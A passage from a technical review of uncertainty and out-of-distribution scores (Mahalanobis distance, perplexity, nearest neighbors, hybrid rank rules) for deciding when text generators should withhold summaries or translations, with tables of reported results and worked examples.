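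The table gives some of their AUROCs. They call the likelihood score MSP but normalize it for length, so it ranks outputs the same way perplexity does.

| Model and familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | MD, encoder | MD, decoder | Robust density, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBART, English to German | French sentences | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| mBART, English to German | Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
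| mBART, English to Russian | French sentences | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| mBART, English to Russian | Reddit comments | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| BART, BBC articles | Film reviews | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| BART, film reviews | BBC articles | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| T5, English questions | The same questions in Russian | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| T5, English questions | Questions from another collection | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

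The two signals can disagree sharply when a model copies its input. Given a French sentence, the English–German model often copied it into its output with high probability. One such copy had a likelihood score of 0.05 but an encoder MD of 0.97, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the English–Russian model, likelihood was better than encoder MD at detecting French sentences, Reddit comments and audiobook transcripts. Robust density estimation scored a perfect 1.00 on the transcripts but did badly when BBC articles were the familiar text. PCA keeps the directions in which familiar text varies most, and unfamiliar text may differ from familiar text in the directions that PCA discards.

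Encoder states were the safer choice for question answering. Answers in these collections average only three or four tokens, so the decoder states probably contain little information about how unusual the question was.

Results also depend on how the hidden states are combined. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried taking the maximum of each coordinate instead of the mean, and using all layers instead of only the last. For audiobook transcripts given to the English–Russian model, encoder MD had an AUROC of 0.86 with the mean of the last layer and 0.13 with the maximum over all layers. The mean of the last layer was the most stable overall, and most of the later work discussed here uses it.

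These tests are fairly easy because shuffled words and a foreign language are drastic changes. Refusing is also usually right in such cases. The English–German model's translations scored 31 on familiar text and 9 on shuffled text under BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 based on word sequences shared with a reference translation. Encoder MD added about 2 seconds to 150 seconds of translation, whereas an ensemble of five models took more than 9,500 seconds.

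### Thin evidence on nearest neighbors

Text generation systems have mostly used nearest-neighbor search to change their output. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2020) describes a system that looks up decoder states similar to the current one in a store of translated examples, then uses the tokens that followed them to adjust its next-token probabilities. The system does not produce a score for deciding when to abstain.

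Few studies have tested nearest-neighbor distance as a warning signal for generators. The main evidence comes from two studies of the same summarization and translation tasks. Both measured only how well the score detects out-of-distribution text, not whether it ranks outputs by quality.

Ren and colleagues tried k-nearest-neighbor distance on summarization with k = 1000, the value its inventors recommended, and found it generally weaker than RMD. On output embeddings, for example, its AUROC was 0.860 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.791 for Newsroom, while RMD's was 0.958 and 0.962. They did not tune k, so a better value might have narrowed the gap.

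*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with plain MD, and neither method was clearly better in its results. For summaries, nearest-neighbor distance had a lower average AUROC than MD on input embeddings (0.804 against 0.884) and a slightly higher one on output embeddings (0.885 against 0.860). For translations, the two tied at 0.71 on input embeddings, and nearest-neighbor distance scored higher on output embeddings (0.744 against 0.715).

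The repeat study also did not reproduce some of the 2022 figures. Output MD separated CNN and Daily Mail stories from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.944 in the original study but only 0.627 in the new one, although the AUROC for input MD hardly changed. One possible cause is that Ren and colleagues fitted the output Gaussian to reference summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues describe fitting it to states from the model's own output.

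Perplexity's performance changed even more. It had been worse than chance at detecting subtitles and information technology text (0.359 and 0.343), but with the retrained translator it reached 0.91 on both. On average it beat plain MD for translation. The two translators had the same architecture and training collection, but Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. Nobody has isolated the reason for the difference, but the weak perplexity results for translation may be specific to one model.

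Hofmann and colleagues argue that the larger problem is averaging the token vectors before measuring any distance. Suppose every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can tell the two kinds apart. Their method learns several weighted averages, each of which emphasizes different tokens. On input embeddings for summarization, it raised the average AUROC from 0.884 with plain MD to 0.989. (Later work on large language models computes a distance for each token.)

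### When one Gaussian fits badly

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, object to MD's use of a single Gaussian, which assumes that familiar embeddings form one cluster. When they projected the encoder states of translation models onto two dimensions, they saw several clusters. Classifiers can avoid this problem because their training data have labels. The standard method, described in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), computes a separate mean for each class and measures the distance to the nearest one, but text generators have no such classes.

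Fitting a single Gaussian to clustered data can make MD misleading. Suppose hidden states are one-dimensional and familiar texts form two equal clusters, centered at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both has mean 0 and variance 10. A typical familiar text at 3 then has an MD of 0.9, while a text at 0 has an MD of 0 and so counts as the most familiar, although almost no familiar text lies there.

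Darrin and colleagues' alternative, RAINPROOF, uses only the model's next-token probability distributions. One version measures how far these distributions lie, on average, from a uniform distribution. A second version averages them over the whole output and finds the most similar average in a reference set, so it is a nearest-neighbor method that uses probabilities instead of hidden states.

The tests covered shifts in language, domain and dialogue. Language shifts included Catalan input to a model trained on Spanish, and domain shifts included medical and parliamentary text. In the dialogue tests, a task-oriented chatbot received other kinds of conversation. The AUROCs were as follows.

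| Score | Language | Domain | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| MD | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| RAINPROOF without reference text | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| RAINPROOF with reference text | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

MD did worse than the better version of RAINPROOF in every test, but much better than likelihood on language and dialogue. A Gaussian that fits poorly can still work if unfamiliar text mostly lies outside all the clusters. The gap between clusters matters only if unfamiliar text falls into it, and we can't tell from the test results how often that happens.

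Subtracting a background distance from MD does not correct this error. If the background in the one-dimensional case has mean 0 and variance 20, the RMD is 0 in the gap and 0.45 at the cluster, so the gap still wrongly gets the lower score. Defenders of MD can also point out that Darrin and colleagues tested it without a background correction, and that RMD detected nearby domains much better in the 2022 experiments.

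Fine-tuning is a better reason to expect familiar text to form a single cluster. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) found that MD beat other methods at spotting unfamiliar requests to dialogue systems. They attribute this to fine-tuning, which made the representations of familiar requests more homogeneous. Their models were classifiers, but a summarizer fine-tuned on one news source might benefit in the same way. A general-purpose language model is less likely to produce a single cluster because it handles many tasks and subjects. On BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that follows instructions, MD detected German, a language its developers had not specifically trained it on, with an AUROC of only 0.66.

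If MD's main weakness were its poor handling of several clusters, nearest-neighbor distance should consistently beat it, because that method doesn't assume a single cluster. Hofmann and colleagues found mixed results, which suggests that the clusters are at most part of the problem.

### When unfamiliar text forms a tight group

Even a well-fitted Gaussian can rank unfamiliar text backwards. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, splits the average MD of any group of texts into two parts:

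average MD = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C)

Here ν is the group's mean and C is its covariance. The first term measures how far ν lies from the mean of the familiar text. The second term, the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ⁻¹C, measures how widely the group scatters around ν.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, in-domain text has an average MD of 0 + 2 = 2. An unfamiliar group with mean (2, 0) and variances 0.4 and 0.1 has an average MD of 2²/4 + (0.4/4 + 0.1/1) = 1.2. The group's mean is off to one side, but its members vary little around it, so on average they look more familiar than in-domain text.

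Saghir found this pattern in a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, using nine features that summarize how hidden states change from layer to layer. With ordinary tweets as the reference, distance had an AUROC of 0.444 for detecting hateful tweets of similar length. A classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features contained useful information, but distance tended to place hateful tweets closer to the reference than ordinary ones. For ironic tweets, the AUROC was 0.435 with distance and 0.614 with the classifier. A distance based on ten nearest neighbors also tended to place ironic tweets closer to the reference than ordinary ones.

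To test the explanation, Saghir spread the hateful tweets' feature vectors around their own mean until they varied as widely as the ordinary tweets' vectors. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. In ten other evaluations, however, five AUROCs were above chance and five were inconclusive, so reversals were not the rule. The features also differ from the averaged states that Ren and colleagues used, so the effect may differ in size for summarizers and translators, though the formula applies to any MD.

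Length can distort distance scores as well as likelihood. On a spam-detection task, the AUROC of another score built from hidden states fell from 0.919 on the raw data to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. An average over few tokens tends to vary more than an average over many, so a short text may lie far from the mean just because it is short.

### What filtering by distance did to translations

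Darrin and colleagues also measured how filtering affected translation quality. They set each score's threshold to withhold about 20 percent of in-domain sentences and measured the BLEU of the remaining translations. The average was 48.1 without filtering. Filtering by MD raised it by 2.2 points and withheld 33.5 percent of all sentences, while filtering by likelihood raised it by 7.2 points and withheld 25.5 percent. The comparison may favor likelihood somewhat, because the researchers fine-tuned the translation model further for that score.

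Filtering by MD helped when the input was in the wrong language, but not under domain shifts. Unfiltered translations of wrong-language input had an average BLEU of 18.3, against 60.5 for in-domain sentences, so filtering raised the overall average by 5.2 points. Under domain shifts, translations of unfamiliar sentences scored almost as well as those of familiar ones (43.3 against 46.9). Filtering by MD still removed 63 percent of the unfamiliar sentences, and translations of the rest were no better on average than before. The overall average fell by 0.7 points, while filtering by likelihood raised it by 4.7.

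## Why distance and likelihood might complement each other

Distance alone was a worse filter for translations than likelihood alone, so the case for using it depends on what it adds. The argument for combining the two scores has five premises:

1. Likelihood reflects ambiguity in the task.
2. Distance reflects a lack of training data.
3. The two scores therefore make different mistakes.
4. Unfamiliar input tends to produce worse output.
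5. There is a definable body of familiar text to measure distance from.

The first two premises rely on the common distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

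### The argument's origin in image classification

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate score for each kind of uncertainty in image classifiers. It measures aleatoric uncertainty with softmax entropy, which is high when a classifier spreads its probability over several labels. It measures epistemic uncertainty with the density of training images around a new image in hidden-state space, estimated with one Gaussian per class.

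They tested the scores on handwritten digits, including ambiguous ones with several plausible labels, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar input. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing were arbitrary. Density separated digits from clothing, but not clear digits from ambiguous ones. When they trained on more of the digits, density rose and entropy stayed roughly the same, as expected from their definitions.

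One model's entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar input. If we train several classifiers on the same data and average their predictions, the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the classifiers' average entropy plus a term for their disagreement. For example, this total could be 0.6 for both a familiar and an unfamiliar image, with disagreement contributing 0.1 on the familiar image and 0.4 on the unfamiliar one. The classifiers' own entropies would then average 0.5 on the familiar image and 0.2 on the unfamiliar one, so at least one classifier must be more confident about the unfamiliar image. An operator who has trained only one classifier can't know whether it behaves this way.

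Mukhoti and colleagues therefore check density first. If it is low, they trust neither the prediction nor its entropy. They use entropy to judge whether an image is ambiguous only when density is high. Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, also found aleatoric estimates unreliable on out-of-distribution input.

Ren and colleagues applied the argument to text, with perplexity in place of entropy and hidden-state distance in place of density. They cited it to explain why their two scores complemented each other in predicting quality, but did not separately test whether perplexity tracks ambiguity. The analogy is loose in one respect, because an ambiguous image usually has only one correct label and so carries a risk of error, while a good summary can have high perplexity just because other wordings would also work.

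### Whether the scores match the two kinds of uncertainty

The largest test of the pairing also used images. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They measured ambiguity by how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label. For nearly all methods, the rank correlation between uncertainty and this disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. The exception was Mahalanobis distance (MD), which showed no correlation. These results moderately support the first premise and suggest that distance does not respond to ambiguity.

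The evidence that distance reflects missing data is weaker. Mukhoti and colleagues' own method was the worst in the benchmark at detecting corrupted images, with an AUROC of 0.675. MD was the best, but the researchers had tuned it on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its advantage vanished with stronger corruptions.

One known cause of failure is feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. MD detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. To prevent collapse, Mukhoti and colleagues constrained their network during training so that distances between hidden states roughly preserved distances between inputs. Without the constraint, two older network designs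 assigned overlapping densities to digits and clothing. Ren and colleagues describe no such constraint on their summarizer or translator.

Distance can also fail even when the network has learned the relevant features, because Mahalanobis distance (MD) includes irrelevant directions as well. Li and colleagues raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average by using knowledge of the unfamiliar images to choose directions, but the best directions for one collection worked badly on others.

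Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe a learner that has narrowed a yes–no question down to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models left. If it means distance from the training data, the uncertainty depends on how many training examples lie near the question. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) similarly notes that researchers use density, information and variance to define the term.

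This dispute may matter little for abstention. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that a system should reject both its errors on familiar input and its predictions on unfamiliar input, so it needs to separate correct predictions from both but doesn't need to tell the two apart. Because training fits softmax probabilities to the correct labels, they should separate correct predictions from errors on familiar images better than scores based on features alone. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found this pattern in medical imaging, where feature-based scores were better at detecting unfamiliar input and confidence-based scores were better at detecting failures.

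What matters for selective generation is therefore whether distance helps predict quality among outputs with similar likelihood, whatever kind of uncertainty it measures.

### Whether the scores make different mistakes

*CORE* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, gives a geometric reason to expect distance and confidence scores to make different mistakes. A classifier multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to compute its label scores, so any part of the hidden state that the matrix maps to zero cannot affect the classifier's confidence, though it can still affect a distance score.

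This reason applies only partly to text. A generator's vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in its hidden state, so its next-token probabilities can preserve nearly all the information in the final layer. Perplexity loses most of that information because it uses only the probability of the token the model chose. This explanation would fit the strong results of RAINPROOF, which detects unfamiliar text from the full probability distributions.

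On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between MD and the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax classifier. When they used formulas to split a single method's total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, the correlation between the parts was at least 0.78. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) argues that a high correlation doesn't prove the split failed, since accurate estimates must correlate if the true uncertainties do. But Mucsányi and colleagues had estimated the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at 0.45 or less, which would leave much of the 0.78 unexplained.

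However, a low correlation does not make a score useful, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with likelihood. In the same benchmark, MD was clearly the worst method for deciding when to abstain on familiar images. Li and colleagues tested a sum of normalized MD and softmax confidence. The sum detected unfamiliar textures better than either score alone for some models, but had no clear advantage on two other collections.

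The summaries from 2022 provide more direct evidence. The table shows the average human rating in each collection and the correlation (Kendall's τ) between the ratings and each score with its sign reversed.

| Collection | Average rating | Perplexity | Input RMD | Output RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (in-domain) | 0.698 | 0.256 | 0.015 | 0.053 |
| CNN/DailyMail (near) | 0.624 | 0.186 | −0.033 | 0.177 |
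| Reddit TIFU (far) | 0.450 | 0.081 | 0.017 | 0.214 |
| SAMSum (far) | 0.376 | 0.068 | 0.133 | 0.314 |
| All four together | – | 0.300 | 0.336 | 0.385 |

As the argument predicts, perplexity was useful on BBC articles, where output RMD was nearly useless, and the reverse was true on anecdotes and chat dialogues. Input RMD was little help in ranking summaries within most collections. Its τ of 0.336 on all four together comes mainly from differences between the collections.

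Translations did not show the same reversal. Perplexity had a higher τ than either version of RMD in all ten collections. Input RMD's τ ranged from −0.071 on the Koran to 0.197 on legal text. Distance could still help rank translations from a mixture of sources, but it added little information about which translations from one source were bad.

### Whether unfamiliar input produces worse output

The average ratings in the table fall steadily as the input becomes less familiar. Translation quality also tends to fall, but less consistently. The Koran, subtitles and Reddit comments all had high input RMD and poor translations (BLEURT of 0.491 to 0.565). However, translations of legal text and the 2014 news were better than in-domain ones.

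The premise therefore concerns averages over sources, and how well it holds depends on which sources a system receives. Input RMD worked on the pooled summaries because the unfamiliar collections happened to be the ones the model summarized badly. It would help much less in a system that received only news, where average ratings hardly differed between publishers.

### Four test cases

A text generator given a strange input may produce fluent boilerplate, such as the BBC summarizer's "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase is easy to predict once it has begun, so this one could well have low perplexity, though Ren and colleagues do not report the figure. Output distance has a better chance of catching it because the sentence is unlike the reference summaries. Ren and colleagues' combined score placed both copyright notices among the three most suspicious summaries of CNN and Daily Mail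 stories. Likelihood failed more clearly when the English–German translator copied a French sentence with high probability, even though the sentence's encoder distance was near the maximum.

An input can be ambiguous even when its subject is familiar to the model. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. Suppose a model gives one country's date a probability of 0.5 and another's 0.4. Its MSP score is at least 0.5, which may be enough to trigger abstention, while the distance score stays low because the subject is familiar. They cite an estimate that 56 percent of the test questions in a collection of Google queries are ambiguous in similar ways. Likelihood helps only if the model divides its probability among the possible answers, which many post-trained models fail to do. Abstaining may also be the wrong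 response, since the system could ask which country the user means. This option makes the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate, because the user's reply would remove an ambiguity that more training data could not.

Suppose a model writes a short biography of a well-known politician and gives the wrong birth year with high probability. Perplexity is low because the text is predictable, and distance is low because the model has processed many similar biographies. Any combined score that rises only when one of these two rises will rank the biography among the safest outputs, whatever the weights. Li and colleagues similarly point out that a classifier's confidence is computed from its hidden state, so neither confidence nor distance can separate two inputs whose hidden states are indistinguishable. Catching the wrong year requires other evidence, such as a source to check it against.

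Adding distance to perplexity can hurt when the model handles an unfamiliar source well. Input RMD flags the 2014 news as unfamiliar, for example, even though its translations are good. In a mixed stream, the combined score would make the system abstain on many of these translations before worse ones from the familiar source. Distance also did little to identify the bad translations within the news collection, with a τ of 0.091 against 0.337 for perplexity. The harm would be smaller if all the input came from this collection, because adding the same penalty to every output doesn't change their order.

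### What counts as familiar text for a large language model

A summarizer fine-tuned on BBC articles has a natural reference set in a sample of those articles, but general-purpose language models have no obvious equivalent. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that the pretraining data for these models are extremely large and usually unpublished. Publishing the data would not solve the problem, because a model probably performs unevenly on them and could perform poorly on some tasks. Closeness to pretraining text would then be weak evidence of a good answer.

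A subject can also appear in the training data too rarely for the model to have learned it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a version of this in a toy setting with two sources, only one of which carries information about the answer. If all the training data come from the uninformative source, adding more does not reduce the uncertainty, but a single noise-free example from the other source removes it. If a small share η of the data comes from the informative source, the learner needs on the order of 1/η examples before the uncertainty falls much, or roughly a million if the share is one in a million. The total size of a training set therefore does not show whether it contains enough of the right data.

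RMD's background correction has another problem with general-purpose models, because broad web text is a large part of their training data. If the two fitted Gaussians were identical, the RMD of every text would be zero.

Researchers therefore replace the pretraining data with a smaller reference set chosen for the task. Vazhentsev and colleagues run the model on example prompts, judge its answers, and use the hidden states of tokens from the answers that pass a quality threshold. Distance then measures how far a new answer lies from earlier good answers. This is closer to what an operator wants to know, but it no longer measures missing training data. The method also requires judged examples from the task, and a correct answer can look unfamiliar because the examples include nothing like it, even if the model saw many similar texts during pretraining.

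## Rules for combining the two scores, and their first tests on summaries and translations

The system must combine the two scores into one number to compare with its threshold. Adding the raw scores fails because their scales differ. A summary's perplexity might be 2 or 6, while its relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) might be −40 or 60, so RMD would determine the result of almost every comparison. Researchers have mostly either replaced the scores with ranks or learned a weight for each score from outputs of known quality.

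### Percentile ranks and regression

Ren and colleagues tried both approaches. Their percentile-rank sum takes a batch of N outputs and sorts them from least to most uncertain, once by perplexity and once by RMD. An output in position R has a percentile rank of

PR = 100 × R / N

and its combined score is the sum of its two percentile ranks. The distance can be either input RMD or output RMD.

This rule has no parameters to tune and needs no quality labels. Ranks are evenly spaced, so both scores have the same spread and carry equal weight. Ranking also discards the size of the differences between scores. A rise in perplexity from 2.0 to 2.1 counts as much as a rise from 4.5 to 6.0 if no other output falls within either range.

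Their second rule is a linear regression that predicts quality from three scores:

predicted quality = b₀ + b₁ × perplexity + b₂ × input RMD + b₃ × output RMD

They fitted the coefficients on a random 10 percent of the data, using BLEURT to measure the quality of translations and ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, for summaries. Unlike the rank sum, a regression can give a useless score a weight near zero, but it needs outputs of known quality. Because the split was random, the regression was presumably fitted on examples from the same collections as the outputs it later ranked. An operator whose system receives text from a new source would not have that advantage.

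### Hybrid uncertainty quantification

A regression applies the same weights to every output, although perplexity was much more useful on BBC articles than on chat dialogues. Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) changes how the two scores are combined as distance grows. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues introduced it for classifiers, such as toxic-comment detectors, in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (2023). Vazhentsev and colleagues adapted it to generated text in their 2025 paper on token-level distances, using MSP as the likelihood score.

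HUQ needs a reference set of held-out outputs, two thresholds and a weight. Call the likelihood score L and the distance score M. An output counts as in-domain if M is at most δ_min, and an in-domain output counts as ambiguous if L is above δ_max. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the share that likelihood receives far from familiar text. The combined score is then:

- for an in-domain output that is not ambiguous, the rank of L among the in-domain members of the reference set;
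- for an ambiguous in-domain output, the rank of L in the whole reference set;
- for any other output, (1 − α) × the rank of M + α × the rank of L, both in the whole reference set.

The first case favors familiar text because it ranks an output only against the in-domain members of the reference set. If 200 of 1,000 reference outputs are in-domain, a typical in-domain output ranks around 100. An output with a distance just above δ_min might rank 500th on likelihood and 201st on distance, for a score of about 350 when α is 0.5. A tiny difference in distance can therefore change the score a lot. If δ_min is so low that nothing counts as in-domain, HUQ becomes a weighted rank sum, and with α at 0.5 it orders outputs exactly as the percentile-rank sum would on the same reference set.

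Researchers disagree about whether to use likelihood when the input is far from familiar text. Mukhoti and colleagues, whose image classifiers inspired combining the two scores, ignore it for such inputs. Vazhentsev and colleagues keep it because models can generalize, so their probabilities are still informative. In *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025), Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues object to simply adding the scores. They argue that ambiguity is undefined for an input such as an animal photograph given to a digit classifier, so adding an estimate of it makes the total arbitrary. The 2022 results suggest that the answer depends on the task, since perplexity remained useful for ranking unfamiliar translations but not far-OOD summaries.

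Choosing α and the thresholds requires labeled data. In the classification experiments, Vazhentsev and colleagues set aside 20 percent of the training data and searched over 11 values of α, five of δ_min and three of δ_max. They tested HUQ on eight datasets with two pre-trained language models, BERT and ELECTRA. Their measure sums the losses on the predictions that remain at each abstention rate, so lower is better.

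With Mahalanobis distance (MD) as the distance score, HUQ did better than either of its two scores alone on six of the eight datasets for each model, though some of the gains were tiny. One of the largest gains was on a dataset of newsgroup posts sorted by topic, where ELECTRA's total was 433 with softmax confidence alone, 436 with distance alone and 383 with HUQ. On Amazon reviews, distance alone was much worse than confidence alone (4,693 against 3,529), and HUQ's total of 3,551 was slightly worse than that of confidence alone.

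HUQ helped least where the test data differed most from the training data. The researchers trained a classifier to tell training texts from test texts, and the better it did, the smaller HUQ's gain tended to be (the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.8). They suggest that most errors under a large shift come from unfamiliar inputs, which distance alone detects well. Their ELECTRA results don't fit this explanation, because softmax confidence alone beat the density score used in this comparison on the four datasets with the clearest shifts. Distance may instead have flagged many unfamiliar texts that the model classified correctly.

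The scores can also be converted to calibrated probabilities instead of ranks. In *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) study a system that infers people's intentions from text paired with images or video. They convert one score into the probability a that the inputs don't match, and another into the probability b of a wrong answer when they do match. The total risk is a + (1 − a)b, so a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 give 0.44. This rule counts every mismatch as a failure, so applying it to hidden-state distance would require care, because a generator can still respond correctly to unfamiliar input.

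### Five summaries under three rules

Suppose a summarizer has written five summaries, and summary D is boilerplate like the copyright notice. These five summaries are also the reference set. For HUQ, an RMD below 0 counts as in-domain, α is 0.1, and δ_max is high enough that no in-domain summary counts as ambiguous.

| Summary | Perplexity | RMD | Percentile rank, perplexity | Percentile rank, RMD | Rank sum | HUQ |
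|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | −30 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 3.0 | −35 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 2 |
| C | 4.5 | −40 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 3 |
| D (boilerplate) | 2.0 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 4.6 |
| E | 6.0 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 180 | 4.1 |

An operator who relies on perplexity withholds E first, then C, B, A and finally D, the boilerplate. With the rank sum, the operator withholds E first and D second, which is a clear improvement. But A, B and C now tie at 100. All three look familiar and their RMDs differ by only 10 points, yet these differences completely cancel the perplexity order.

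HUQ avoids the tie by ignoring distance when it ranks familiar summaries. D scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 and E scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1, so the operator withholds D first, then E, C, B and A. This successful ordering depends on α. At 0.5, D's score falls to 3 and ties with C's. At 0.9, D scores 1.4, and the operator would withhold C and B before the boilerplate.

### Ranks depend on the reference set

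In the same example, adding two ordinary summaries to the batch can reverse the rank sum's result for D. F has a perplexity of 2.04 and an RMD of −50, and G has a perplexity of 2.06 and an RMD of −45. Both are more familiar than A, B and C, with perplexities between D's and A's. D is now first of seven on perplexity and last on RMD, so its positions add up to 8, while A, B and C each total 9. The operator would now withhold A, B and C before D, the boilerplate, although none of the original summaries has changed.

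A deployed system often has to decide about one output at a time, so it needs a stored reference set. A fixed set prevents new outputs from reversing earlier comparisons, but all scores above the set's maximum get the same rank. If the largest RMD in the set is 30, outputs with RMDs of 60 and 600 get the same rank on distance. With only in-domain text in the set, slightly and extremely unfamiliar outputs would therefore be ranked nearly alike.

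Kotelevskii and colleagues faced a similar problem with a more general rule, which needs no quality labels. They treat each input's uncertainty scores as the coordinates of a point. They then use optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points with the least overall movement, to pair the points for in-domain inputs with points from a simple reference distribution. An input's combined score is the distance from its match to the origin.

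Without a correction, an input with scores far outside the in-domain range would map near the average reference point and so might look only moderately uncertain. To prevent this, the researchers add artificial points at five times the largest in-domain value of each score.

### When equal weighting helps

A sum with equal weights can be worse than the better of its two scores, and a short derivation shows when. Standardize both scores to mean 0 and variance 1, with signs chosen so that higher values predict better quality. Let r₁ and r₂ be their correlations with quality, and ρ their correlation with each other. The covariance of the sum with standardized quality is r₁ + r₂, and the variance of the sum is 2 + 2ρ. Therefore

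correlation of the sum with quality = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + ρ))

If r₁ is positive and the larger of the two, the sum beats it only when

r₂ / r₁ > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

If the two scores are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the weaker one must be at least 0.41 times as strong as the better one to help. At ρ = 0.5, the requirement rises to 0.73 because the weaker score adds less new information. At ρ = −0.5, it falls to zero, so any weaker score with a positive correlation helps.

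Input RMD falls far short of this requirement on BBC articles. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.015, about 6 percent of perplexity's 0.256. With ρ at 0, the formula gives a correlation of 0.192 for the sum, and Ren and colleagues observed 0.186. The close match is only illustrative, because they reported Kendall correlations and the formula holds for ordinary (Pearson) ones. With 100 rated summaries, the drop from 0.256 to 0.186 is also only about one standard error.

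Unequal weights can avoid this loss. When the scores are unrelated, weights proportional to r₁ and r₂ give a correlation of √(r₁² + r₂²), which is never below that of the better score. But the operator has to know r₁ and r₂ for the input the system receives, and both varied greatly between collections.

### Combined scores on summaries

When Ren and colleagues pooled the four rated summary collections, the combined scores agreed with human ratings better than either score alone. Kendall's τ was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for output RMD, 0.415 for their rank sum and 0.422 for the regression. A separate neural network that predicts whether a summary follows from its article reached 0.381. With 400 summaries, τ has a standard error of about 0.03, so the evidence for a gain over perplexity is much stronger than the evidence for a gain over output RMD. The regression's small lead over the rank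 sum could easily be due to chance.

The next table gives the results for each collection and the value the formula would predict for the rank sum if perplexity and output RMD were unrelated.

| Collection | Perplexity | Output RMD | Predicted rank sum (ρ = 0) | Observed rank sum | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (in-domain) | 0.256 | 0.053 | 0.218 | 0.250 | 0.235 |
| CNN/DailyMail (near) | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.257 | 0.350 | 0.402 |
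| Reddit TIFU (far) | 0.081 | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| SAMSum (far) | 0.068 | 0.314 | 0.270 | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| All four together | 0.300 | 0.385 | 0.484 | 0.415 | 0.422 |

The largest improvement was on CNN and Daily Mail stories, where the two scores were about equally useful. The observed 0.350 is well above the prediction for unrelated scores. The formula gives that value only if ρ is about −0.5, which would mean that summaries with low perplexity tended to have high output RMD, a pattern that fluent boilerplate would produce.

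On anecdotes and chat dialogues, the rank sum did worse than output RMD alone, as the 0.41 rule predicts. Perplexity was only 0.38 times as strong as output RMD on the anecdotes and 0.22 times as strong on the dialogues, but the rank sum gave it half the weight. An operator who knew that all the input came from such sources would do better to drop perplexity.

Adding more distance scores did not improve the rank sum. With perplexity, input RMD and output RMD, the pooled τ fell from 0.415 to 0.401, perhaps because distance then had two-thirds of the weight. Replacing output RMD with the output classifier lowered the pooled τ to 0.330. On CNN and Daily Mail stories alone, this replacement lowered τ from 0.350 to 0.086, although the classifier had been better than RMD at identifying these stories as unfamiliar.

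### Combined scores on translations

For translations, input RMD was the better score to combine with perplexity. Across all ten collections, the rank sum raised τ with BLEURT from 0.286 to 0.361, compared with 0.352 for the regression and 0.336 for COMET. The results within each collection were mixed.

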